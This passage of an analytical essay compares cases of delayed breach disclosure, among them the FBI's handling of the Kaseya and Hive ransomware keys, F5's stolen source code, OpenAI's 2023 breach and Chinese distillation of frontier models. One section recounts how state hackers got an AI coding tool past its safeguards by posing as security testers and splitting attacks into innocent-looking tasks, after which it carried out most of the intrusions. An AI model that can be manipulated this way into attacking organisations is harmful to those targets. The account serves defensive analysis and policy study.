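Joshua Justice, who owns the Virginia service provider JustTech, told Channel Futures that the attack hit his company and 120 of its 3,000 clients. Resorts could not check guests in over the holiday weekend, and restaurants could not take payments. Justice did not know whether a key would ever appear, so within an hour his staff began wiping machines and restoring backups. They worked 18-hour days and took ten days to get all 120 clients functioning. Most had largely recovered by day 15, four days before Kaseya received the key. A key in the first few days could have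 spared his staff much of this work.

Estimates of the total avoidable loss are rough. Analysts told the Post that victims could have saved millions of dollars in recovery costs. James Comer, the senior Republican on the House committee, later spoke of hundreds of millions but gave no source. *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the Post's report that a government assessment found less harm than officials had first feared, which was part of the reason for holding the key. Even if the total was modest, some businesses could still have been close to failure. One man asked Justice whether he should retire and let his employees go.

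### The FBI's defence to Congress

The Post published its report on 21 September 2021, the day FBI director Christopher Wray testified at a U.S. Senate hearing. Wray said the FBI had to test keys and build a tool to use them, which took a lot of engineering, and that it also had to calculate how to help the most people, because "maximizing impact is always the goal". He stressed that the FBI made such decisions with other agencies. Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, asked whether Wray meant the key had not been ready, but Wray would not discuss a continuing investigation. Peters wanted to know who had approved the delay, whether they had considered the harm to families and businesses, and what the FBI had gained.

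At a House hearing the next day, Representative Jim Langevin compared the FBI to police who keep firefighters away from a burning business to preserve evidence of arson. Wray replied that the FBI had to make sure the water it supplied had no traces of gasoline in it, according to SC Media's *Langevin to FBI*. Langevin still thought the FBI should have given higher priority to helping victims recover.

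Wray's answer is convincing for a decryptor, the program that applies a key to the locked files, because one written by criminals could contain a back door. But the key itself is only data, which somebody else can put into a safe program, as the security company Emsisoft did for Kaseya. Emsisoft extracted the key from what the FBI had provided, built a new decryptor and tested it within ten minutes, according to the Post report quoted by Slashdot. It already knew REvil's software, but without that knowledge the work would have taken about four hours at worst, according to Sims, in *The FBI withheld a decryption key for weeks to run an operation*. The FBI said it tested the decryptor repeatedly in different environments, which would take longer, but testing is unlikely to explain most of the 19 days.

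Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's cyber division, gave a fuller defence at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in November. He repeated the point about criminals' code and said the agencies had agreed it was best "to play the long game". He compared the choice to giving a sick relative a slower treatment that would cause some discomfort but eradicate the disease. Chris Inglis, the national cyber director, added that if investigators acted at once, the criminals might escape and later use their access to companies they had not yet attacked, but that waiting too long would leave too many victims.

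Inglis's argument is serious because future victims count as much as present ones. But Kaseya's customers could not choose between the two approaches, as a patient usually can between treatments, because they did not know that a key existed. The slower approach also did not work as planned, since REvil returned in September and claimed at least eight new victims. When Comer asked whether the FBI had estimated what the delay cost businesses, Vorndran said he was not prepared to answer. Without such an estimate, the agencies could not have made a proper gain/loss assessment.

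As part of the wider investigation, the Justice Department announced on 8 November that it had charged two hackers affiliated with REvil and seized $6.1 million in ransom payments, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Cracking Down on Ransomware* (2021). One of the two, Yaroslav Vasinskyi, whom the FBI held responsible for the Kaseya attack, had been arrested in Poland. No public evidence connects the charges, the seizure or the arrest with the decision to withhold the key.

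Releasing the key may also have revealed less than the FBI feared. In September, REvil wrote on a Russian-language forum that one of its coders had generated the universal key by mistake and sent it out with keys meant for a single victim. REvil had reasons to lie, but if it believed this explanation, it had seen the key in public use for weeks without realising that the FBI had been on its servers.

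### Seven months inside Hive

Hive had attacked more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries since June 2021, according to the Justice Department (2023). Its developers supplied the ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks. In July 2022, agents from the FBI's Tampa office secretly gained access to Hive's control panel. They kept that access for about seven months and gave more than 300 keys to victims under attack and more than 1,000 to earlier victims, according to Nextgov's *Justice 'Hacked the Hackers' of Hive Ransomware, Stopping $130M in Demands* (2023).

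Agents passed on keys "sometimes within hours of encryption", according to a search warrant quoted in SC Media's *Hive takedown illustrates FBI’s evolution towards victim-recovery efforts*. They gave a foreign hospital a decryptor before it had started negotiating. When they saw the early stages of an attack on a university, they told the university how to remove the intruders before Hive could encrypt anything.

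The Justice Department estimated that the keys prevented about $130 million in ransom payments. Its *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks on the Disruption of Hive* gives three examples: a Texas school district facing a $5 million demand, a Louisiana hospital facing a $3 million demand and a food services company facing a $10 million demand. The estimate probably overstates the money saved, because it counts what Hive demanded, and some victims would have refused to pay or negotiated a lower ransom. But it leaves out the value of getting a hospital or school working again sooner.

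Wray said at the press conference announcing the operation that only about 20 per cent of Hive's victims had reported a problem to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023). From inside Hive, agents could see whom the gang was attacking and approach victims who had not come forward.

The investigation eventually led to two servers in Los Angeles that held Hive's critical information. The FBI seized them on the night of 25 January 2023 and took control of the gang's dark-web sites. Attorney General Merrick Garland said investigators had located the servers only very recently, which would explain why they had not acted months earlier.

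But watching also meant letting Hive go on attacking people, including a victim in Florida about 15 days before the announcement. Hive's affiliates also stole data before encrypting it and threatened to publish it. A key could restore the victim's files but could not take back the stolen copies, so a school or hospital that received a key still had to worry that its pupils' or patients' records might be published.

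The Justice Department announced no arrests with the seizure, and ITPro's *FBI's landmark takedown of Hive ransomware 'unlikely' to land significant impact* reported doubts that it would do lasting damage. Most of the measurable benefit had already come from the keys. SC Media's *FBI’s takedown of Hive ransomware operation detailed* quotes Bryan Smith, an FBI section chief, who said that handing out the keys also disrupted Hive, because without revenue the gang's "business would not be a going concern". In the Kaseya case, by contrast, the FBI had treated helping the victims as a threat to its operation against the attackers.

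### How the help stayed secret

Hive could see that a victim had stopped negotiating, but not why. Some victims of any ransomware gang restore from backups or refuse to pay, so one lost ransom would not have looked suspicious. The FBI could also give a victim a key without explaining where it came from. It helped about 300 victims during attacks over about half a year, an average of roughly a dozen a week, and the gang evidently did not work out why so many were not paying.

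Secrecy still depended on the people who received help. Wray thanked victims and companies for "protecting its sensitivities", which suggests that at least some of them knew the operation was confidential. They had good reason to keep quiet, since a careless remark could have prevented the next victim from getting a key. More than 1,000 organisations received keys, yet Hive did not discover the infiltration. A confidential warning therefore need not be limited to a handful of officials, as it was at the Postal Service, if each recipient can use the help without revealing its source.

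Kaseya was a harder case than Hive, and there were reasons to withhold the key beyond those the FBI stated. Even if the FBI had given the key only to the 54 direct victims, fewer organisations than it later helped at Hive, their clients would have recovered at about the same time, during an attack that was already in the news. REvil could have noticed. A single leaked copy of the universal key would also have alerted it.

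That is a reason to distribute the key carefully, not to withhold it from everybody. The FBI could have started with hospitals and a few trusted service providers. Many victims were restoring from backups, so the first recipients could believably have said they had done the same. This might not have worked for long, but even a few days' head start would have been valuable to a hospital.

Former officials thought the FBI had learned from the criticism. Bryan Ware, a former assistant director at CISA, told SC Media that much of the Hive operation was a reaction to what the FBI got wrong, or seemed to get wrong, at Kaseya. The FBI also had a practical interest in changing its approach, since businesses that expect it to withhold help have less reason to call. Garland said the Hive operation began with cooperation from victims, and Vorndran had told Congress in 2021 that the FBI saw at best about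 20 per cent of intrusions in the country. The Justice Department said the FBI later offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims of another ransomware group, Blackcat.

### Where the comparison with espionage fails

Ransomware victims already know they have been attacked, because their files no longer open and the gang is asking for money. The FBI therefore had to hide only the source of its help. A victim of espionage often learns of the intrusion from the warning, and may then alert the intruder by shutting him out, as most of the managers who were warned during the Berkeley case did.

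A spy may also care more than a ransomware gang about losing a particular victim. If a school didn't pay, Hive could attack another target. An intelligence service that loses access to a foreign ministry cannot get the same documents from a random business, so it has more reason to investigate what went wrong, which makes it harder to hide that someone helped the victim.

The biggest difference is that a key can undo much of the harm after a ransomware attack. The FBI could let Hive encrypt a hospital's files and still help the hospital recover them hours later, although the interruption might already have endangered patients. No key can make a foreign government forget documents it has read or take back a stolen AI model's weights. Confidential help against a spy is therefore most useful before he copies anything. After that, it can only limit how much more he takes and what he can do with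 the copy.

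## F5's delayed announcement of stolen source code

A victim can sometimes make stolen material less useful by changing what the thief copied. F5, a Seattle company that makes network equipment, tried to do this in 2025. A state intruder had stolen part of the source code (the program text that programmers write) for its main product, along with notes on flaws F5 had not yet fixed. F5 discovered the breach on 9 August and announced it on 15 October, 67 days later. For the last 33 of those days, it had the US Justice Department's permission to stay silent.

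The F5 case is probably the closest documented parallel to the theft of an AI model, because what the intruders stole could help them attack other people.

### What the intruders took

F5's BIG-IP products typically sit between an organisation's servers and the internet and direct traffic to the right server. Many customers also use them as firewalls or to control who can log in. An attacker who takes over one may be able to read the traffic passing through it and move further into the network. F5's customers include government agencies and 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025).

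F5 described the theft in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP and where its engineers share knowledge. They copied portions of the source code, information about undisclosed flaws, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that they had altered the source code or the systems that turn it into finished software.

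The notes on flaws were the most immediately useful to an attacker, because F5's engineers had already found the flaws. With the source code, the intruders could look for flaws that F5 had missed. A customer's configuration could show them which features the customer used, and so which flaws might work there.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed Chinese state-backed hackers, but China denied involvement. The sources said the intruders broke in during late 2023 through F5 software that the company had left exposed to the internet, against its own advice to customers. If so, the intruders had been in F5's systems for more than 18 months when the company found them. F5 has not said when they copied the files, so they may have been studying the code long before the 67 days began.

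### The US rule on announcing a breach

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies that report to it, mainly publicly traded ones, to announce a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. "Material" means, roughly, important to a reasonable investor. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the intruder.

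A company may wait longer if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. These delays can total 120 days, after which the SEC can allow more.

| Delay | Maximum length | What the Attorney General must find |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 days | Substantial risk to national security or public safety |
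| Additional | 30 days | The same risk continues |
| Final | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances and a continuing risk to national security |

The Department of Justice (2023) stressed in its guidelines on delay requests that the announcement itself must create the risk, so even a very dangerous breach may not qualify. The department expected that companies could usually describe a breach in general terms without endangering anyone, and the rule already lets them omit technical details whose disclosure would hinder their response. The Attorney General can also approve a delay for only some of the facts.

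SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) criticised the exception as too narrow and predicted that obtaining approval within four days would be "quite a feat". The department responds that companies should contact the FBI early, even before they have decided whether a breach is material. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected more broadly that it is generally best to keep an incident quiet until the victim has contained it and closed the way in. The rule makes no general allowance for such a delay.

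The Attorney General has to approve any delay within four business days of the company deciding that the breach is material. The Justice Department approved F5's delay on Friday 12 September. If the department met that deadline, F5 cannot have made its decision before Monday 8 September, a month after it discovered the breach. The approved delay therefore covers only about half of the time F5 stayed silent.

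F5 may have needed the first month to find out what the intruders had taken, but it has not said so. A week after the announcement, its security chief, Christopher Burger, answered customers' questions in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). Asked why the company had not disclosed the breach sooner, he replied that F5 had tried to be "timely, responsible, accurate, and actionable" and had worked closely with law enforcement. His answer does not explain the first month of the delay or the rest of it.

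Little more can be learned from the announcement date. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company has four business days to file after a delay expires. A single 30-day delay from 12 September would have ended on Sunday 12 October, so the filing on 15 October is consistent with one delay and no extension. But F5 also published its quarterly security updates that day and may have timed the announcement to match.

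### Possible reasons for the government's approval

Neither F5 nor the department has published the reason for the delay. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributed it to "ongoing law enforcement considerations", a phrase that could cover several purposes. Three possible reasons at least partly fit the department's guidelines and the known facts.

F5 may have delayed its announcement because investigators were watching the intruders. The guidelines allow a delay to protect a confidential source or an operation against hackers. F5 said it had seen no new unauthorised activity since it began containing the breach. It did not say when containment began, but if it acted promptly, investigators would have had little left to watch in its network. They could still have been watching the same group elsewhere.

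Investigators may also have been looking for other victims. According to Bloomberg's sources, the intruders used malware called Brickstorm. Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence arm, had reported that the group behind Brickstorm stole source code from technology companies, searched it for flaws and used the flaws it found to break into those companies' customers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China*, 2025). An announcement from F5 could have alerted the group's hackers at those other victims. But SecurityWeek noted that Google had recently published a report on Brickstorm. The group therefore already knew that defenders were looking for it, though perhaps not that F5 had found it.

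Finally, F5 may have needed time to write patches. Announcing the theft in August would have told other hackers that BIG-IP had unfixed flaws before customers could install a remedy. It would also have given the thieves a reason to use their notes quickly, before patches made them less valuable. The guidelines permit a delay when an attack used a technique with no known remedy, but that provision concerns how the intruders got in, and F5's reported failure to follow its own advice suggests that a remedy for that existed. The department could instead have relied on its provision for protecting repairs to critical systems.

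One delay could have served all three purposes.

### What F5 did before the announcement

F5 released security updates with its announcement. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said the updates fixed 44 flaws, while the Dutch cyber security centre (NCSC-NL) listed 43 in *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in F5 Networks BIG-IP, F5OS en NGINX App Protect WAF* (2025).

These fixes cannot all be credited to the delay, since F5 publishes security updates every quarter anyway. The company told the news site BleepingComputer that the updates "do address impact from the incident", according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. Burger said they fixed high-severity flaws described in the information the intruders had accessed. He did not say how many of the fixes concerned stolen notes, or whether the notes also described less serious flaws that remained unfixed.

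F5 also replaced credentials, tightened access controls and improved monitoring of its development systems. Two security companies, NCC Group and IOActive, reviewed its source code and found no critical flaws. They also checked for tampering, so F5 could tell customers that its updates were probably safe. Without that check, customers might reasonably have hesitated to install new software from a company that had just lost control of its development systems.

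Releasing the patches and the announcement together made sense. When a company issues a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find what changed and attack customers who have not installed the patch. The announcement gave customers a reason to install the patches quickly. By 22 October they had downloaded the new releases 24,000 times, and F5 had supplied more than 200 custom versions. It is unclear how many devices this protected, because a customer can install one download on many devices or on none.

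### What customers could not do

Although no patches existed, customers could have checked that nobody could reach the devices' management pages from the internet, watched more closely for unusual logins and configuration changes, and searched their networks for Brickstorm. Those whose configuration files the intruders had stolen could have changed any exposed passwords or settings.

With an earlier announcement, customers could also have kept their old logs. One of Bloomberg's sources said the intruders went almost silent inside F5 for more than a year, a tactic hackers typically use against companies that delete logs after about a year. A customer that kept logs for 12 months would have lost the oldest 67 days of records between F5's discovery of the intrusion and its announcement. Those records might have shown whether the same group had broken into the customer's network too.

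F5 could have reduced these losses by warning customers confidentially. The SEC's rule covers public disclosure, and the department's approval allowed F5 to delay that disclosure but did not require it to withhold the news from every customer. It is not publicly known whether F5 or the government warned anyone before 15 October. Bloomberg's sources said that on the day of the announcement, F5 sent customers a guide to finding Brickstorm.

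A warning to every customer would almost certainly have leaked. F5 could more realistically have warned a few government agencies and operators of critical systems, advising them to restrict their management pages and keep their logs, which they could have presented as routine steps. Even that would have carried some risk, because anyone who heard early could have sold F5's shares, which fell by more than 10 per cent on 16 October.

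Investors who had bought shares while F5 stayed silent bore some of the losses from that fall. In *F5, Inc*, Glancy Law invited people who bought shares between 28 October 2024 and 27 October 2025 to join a lawsuit against the company.

Some customers waited even longer to learn how the breach affected them. On 22 October, 74 days after discovering the breach, F5 was still examining the stolen customer files and had notified the customers it had identified so far.

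### The emergency directive

On the day of the announcement, CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 26-01* (2025), ordering federal civilian agencies to identify their F5 products and update them by 22 October. According to Lowenstein Sandler, it also set a deadline of 31 October. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that the source code could give the thief a "technical advantage". CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said the flaws were alarmingly easy to exploit and could lead to "a catastrophic compromise of critical information systems".

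F5 said it knew of no attacks using its undisclosed flaws, and of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said there was no indication that the breach had affected customers' networks. These statements are consistent with CISA's warning, which was about what could happen. But they were weak evidence of safety, because F5 had failed to notice the intruders in its own network for at least a year and could see less of what happened in its customers' networks.

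CISA's urgency is harder to reconcile with the government's approval of a delay a month earlier. Even if the danger demanded "immediate and decisive action" on 15 October, much of it had already existed on 12 September. The patches are the best explanation, since they allowed agencies to act on the warning and attackers to begin studying the fixes. But Burger said the directive also reinforced F5's advice to keep management pages off the internet, which agencies could have followed in September.

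### What emerged in 2026

One of the flaws that F5 fixed in October turned out to be much worse than the company had thought. The flaw, CVE-2025-53521, was in Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls access to applications. F5 had described it as a denial-of-service flaw, meaning that an attacker could use it only to disrupt the device, and scored its severity 7.5 out of 10. In March 2026, F5 learned that an attacker could use it to take control of the device without logging in, which somebody was already doing, and raised the score to 9.8.

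The October patch worked against this attack, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026). Customers who installed it quickly may have escaped. But the original description did not sound urgent, and the head of the security company watchTowr told Cyber Daily that many administrators had probably given the patch lower priority as a result. In April, more than 14,000 systems were still at risk, according to Shadowserver Foundation figures in ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026).

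F5 said in October that it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws. The statement may have been honest, but F5's software contained one. After two months of silence and two outside reviews, the company still did not understand everything it was fixing.

It is unclear whether the theft led to these attacks. Beazley Security's *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* concluded that attackers "appear to have used the stolen data", but F5 has not confirmed this. The attackers could also have found the flaw independently or by studying the October patch.

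F5 did not say when the attacks began, which makes the delay harder to judge. If they began before 15 October, an earlier warning might have led some customers to look for intruders or restrict their devices. If they began afterwards, the silence did little direct harm in this case, and F5's mistaken description of the flaw mattered more.

Attackers were still targeting BIG-IP in September 2026. Researchers at the security company Sophos found a rootkit, malware that hides an intruder's activity, on Access Policy Manager devices. Markovic (2026) explained in *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* that the rootkit kept the attackers' remote-control program in memory, where disk scans would miss it. F5 had described similar behaviour in March.

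Later that month, F5 fixed another flaw in Access Policy Manager that attackers were already exploiting. More than 15,000 installations were potentially at risk, according to *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026). CESNET's *F5 BIG-IP opravuje aktivně zneužívanou zranitelnost* listed affected versions from two product lines that F5 already sold in 2025, so the thieves could have found the flaw in the stolen code if the flaw was already present when the code was stolen and they had copied that part. As of December 2026, no public evidence showed that they had found it this way.

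### Where the parallel with a stolen model ends

F5 could use the delay to prepare patches, which made some of the stolen notes useless against customers who installed them, but an AI developer cannot patch a thief's copy of a model.

The stolen source code is a closer parallel to a stolen AI model than the notes are. F5 cannot take the code back either, and the thieves can keep searching it for unreported flaws. But F5 can also search for flaws, and it promised to start paying outside researchers who find them. As F5 rewrites its software, the stolen code will also differ more and more from what runs on its customers' devices.

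The thieves can harm an F5 customer only by breaking into a device that the customer can update, disconnect or replace. Someone harmed by a stolen model may have no connection with its developer and nothing to update. An AI developer that wanted time to prepare a fix before announcing a theft would therefore have to explain what it would fix and how that would protect anyone from the stolen copy.

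## How AI developers have handled intruders so far

F5 had the US government's permission for part of its silence. In 2023, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told neither the public nor law enforcement about a breach. Since then, Chinese hackers have accessed an AI model as customers and used it to attack other organisations, and Chinese companies have copied models' abilities by asking them millions of questions. None of these episodes involved a state taking a frontier model's weights, and the reasons for keeping quiet differed each time.

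### OpenAI's breach in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that relied on two anonymous sources. Executives told employees about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, but the public did not learn of it until the Times reported it in July 2024.

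The two sources also said the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of nothing linking him to another state. OpenAI reported the breach to neither the FBI nor any other law enforcement agency.

The first reason explains why OpenAI sent no notices to customers, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the news from other AI developers, who could have checked whether the same person had tried to enter their messaging systems. OpenAI's belief about the hacker's identity is hard to rely on because the company formed it without asking the FBI, which could have compared the hacker's methods with those of groups it already knew. Even a private individual can sell what he steals. Telling the FBI in confidence would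 have been a small burden on the company and would not have required telling the public.

Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way, and asked how seriously OpenAI took security. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His criticism holds even if the hacker acted alone, as the executives believed, since a spy service could presumably enter the same network.

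OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. It has since appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board.

The loss may not have seemed serious at the time. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times that a theft of Anthropic's latest technology would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. Her judgement was about the models of 2024, and a developer would have to reassess the harm for each new model.

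The breach also shows that outsiders can conclude little from a lack of news about stolen weights. OpenAI kept this theft from the public for more than a year, and the news came out because two people talked to a newspaper. A larger theft from another developer could still be secret because its employees kept quiet.

### Anthropic's ten days of mapping in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations. It concluded with high confidence that they worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the hackers had targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them.

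These hackers were customers who misused their Anthropic accounts, so they did not need to enter the company's network. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms testing clients' defences, and split each attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. In that time it banned accounts as it identified them, without waiting to finish the map, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also notified industry partners.

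Anthropic made a very different choice from the Postal Service investigators, and its position made that choice easier. The hackers had worked through Anthropic's own service, so the company could presumably keep studying a banned account's records. A victim who disconnects an intruder usually has less evidence to study.

Waiting would also have been unusually dangerous. Claude could examine a target, write the code to break in and start exploring the network in one to four hours, with a few minutes of human review. Searching a database and sorting the stolen records took it another two to six hours. An extra month of watching, as at Littleton, would have given these hackers time for many break-ins.

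Banning accounts one by one risked alerting the group with each ban. It could then open new accounts or switch to another company's model, which is why the notices to industry partners were useful. Anthropic has not said whether the group tried either.

A ban also could not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. In one example in the report, Claude created a hidden user account that would let them return, and Anthropic found evidence that they had handed their access to other teams. Only the victims could remove the hackers, so the confidential warning probably mattered more to the victims than the ban did. Anthropic said it notified organisations "as appropriate", which could mean all 30 targets or only those the hackers had broken into.

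Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign. It did not explain why it waited about seven weeks after the mapping ended. The delay probably did little harm to organisations that had already been told in confidence, but others had no description of a new kind of attack in the meantime. The report described methods to look for but included no indicators of compromise. File names would not have helped much, because the hackers mostly used freely available tools, but server addresses might have.

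Anthropic said it went public to help others defend themselves. It also had a commercial interest in how people understood the episode, and its report argued that the abilities the hackers had misused make Claude crucial for defence. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had to correct the report within a day. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

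Anthropic could shut the hackers out because they needed its service. If they had been running a stolen copy of the model, Anthropic would have had no account to ban.

### Six companies that copied models by questioning them

A company can also take some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and American developers' terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing ones. Chinese companies got around these restrictions with false accounts and middlemen who resell access.

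On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six of these companies in a joint advisory on distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that a government can be aware of something without directing it. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

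Unlike stealing a model's weights, distillation does not reproduce the original model. The agencies said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Yet British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

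The developers knew about much of the copying long before the agencies spoke about it. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people they thought were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and Microsoft told OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025). In January 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing signs of copying by DeepSeek, and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it.

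More than a year later, on 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing efforts to copy its models, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all disclosed such campaigns.

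| Company | When the copying took place, according to the agencies | An earlier public accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | January 2025, by Sacks |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | February 2026, by Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | February 2026, by Anthropic |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Around April 2026, by Anthropic |

The official naming therefore came more than 19 months after the first public accusation against DeepSeek, but only six and a half months after Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot and MiniMax. In the meantime the developers had some idea of what was happening, unlike the postal workers, who did not know that anyone had taken their records. But each developer could see only its own part of the activity, because the Chinese companies spread their requests over several developers and resellers.

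### Why the official naming took so long

The agencies gave no reason for their timing, but part of the explanation is that the copying spread. StepFun's took place between late 2025 and early 2026, and the agencies dated Z.AI's only to "by mid-2026". They could hardly have named all six companies much earlier, though they could have named DeepSeek.

The agencies' chronology was also inconsistent, despite the extra time. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September.

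Some evidence suggests that watching the copying was useful. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This gave Anthropic what it called "unprecedented visibility" into how such a campaign works from start to finish. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not say whether it left MiniMax's accounts open on purpose. No public evidence shows that investigators asked any developer to leave accounts open, or that the agencies held back their advisory to protect an operation.

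The best evidence for another motive concerns trade. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a blacklist of companies that Americans cannot export to without a licence. The department had still not published the listing in June 2026 because the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Listings for more than 100 other companies were also pending.

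Officials may have delayed the advisory for the same reason, but the evidence concerns the blacklist, and other events suggest otherwise. On 23 April 2026, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that this could complicate the visit. TechRadar reported that the State Department, in a cable that mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The administration was therefore not avoiding the subject that spring, although an accusation harms China less than blacklisting does.

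By November, tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and new American limits on access to overseas data centres were delaying Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the delay the blocks caused. But they could still be useful two years after the copying began, because a company that distils a model has to keep getting new answers from it.

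### Worse answers for suspected copiers

The agencies also advised developers to subtly alter their models' answers for accounts they suspect of distillation. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the altered answers could have shallower reasoning or a different style, and the developer would not tell the account holder, because a copier who knew would switch to another account.

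Giving a suspected copier worse answers resembles the noise that Stoll's staff put on the telephone line at Berkeley. The developer can keep watching him while making what he takes less valuable. But the developer can also suspect the wrong customer, and an ordinary business that sends many similar questions might then pay for worse answers with no way of finding out. The Chinese companies also know what to expect, because the agencies published the advice. According to the agencies, the companies were already checking the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures.

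### Telling an investigative silence from a reputational one

Outsiders usually learn that an intrusion was kept secret only after the secrecy ends, and whoever kept it secret then has an incentive to say they did so to protect an investigation. Some of the surrounding facts are harder to misrepresent.

The simplest way to test whether a company kept quiet to protect an investigation is to check whether any investigators knew of the breach. OpenAI cannot have been protecting an FBI investigation, because the FBI had not heard of the breach. If investigators did know, the company may still have had other reasons for silence. F5 told the government, and the Justice Department found a reason to delay disclosure, but F5's managers may also have been relieved to put off the bad news.

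Dates help more with a case like F5's. If a company stays quiet because investigators are watching an intruder, that reason weakens once the company has evicted the intruder, unless investigators are still watching him elsewhere or preparing a takedown. OPM stayed quiet after its reason had lapsed. Embarrassment can keep a company quiet long after the eviction. OPM and OpenAI were both still silent about their breaches when The New York Times found out about them.

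Whom a company told can also suggest why it kept a breach quiet. An organization protecting an operation can often warn a few people who are able to act discreetly, as Anthropic did while it was still mapping the espionage campaign. If the concern is reputation, the riskiest people to tell are customers, regulators and competitors, who are often the people best able to use a warning. OpenAI told its own staff. But a lack of warnings does not prove that the motive was embarrassment, since the FBI kept the Kaseya key from every victim to protect a real operation it was planning.

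The details a victim omits when it finally discloses a breach can also be revealing. Investigators have reason to hide how they found an intruder and which of his tools they recognise. They have much less reason to hide what he took, at least once he knows they have found him, because he has the files. OPM's vague statement of July 2014 kept the public from learning the nature of the stolen documents, which X1 already knew.

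Many decisions to stay silent will have more than one motive, and sometimes the motive is something other than protecting an investigation or a reputation. The unpublished blacklist was a matter of trade policy. An official who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing could say the delay protected intelligence sources, and nobody outside the government could easily contradict him.

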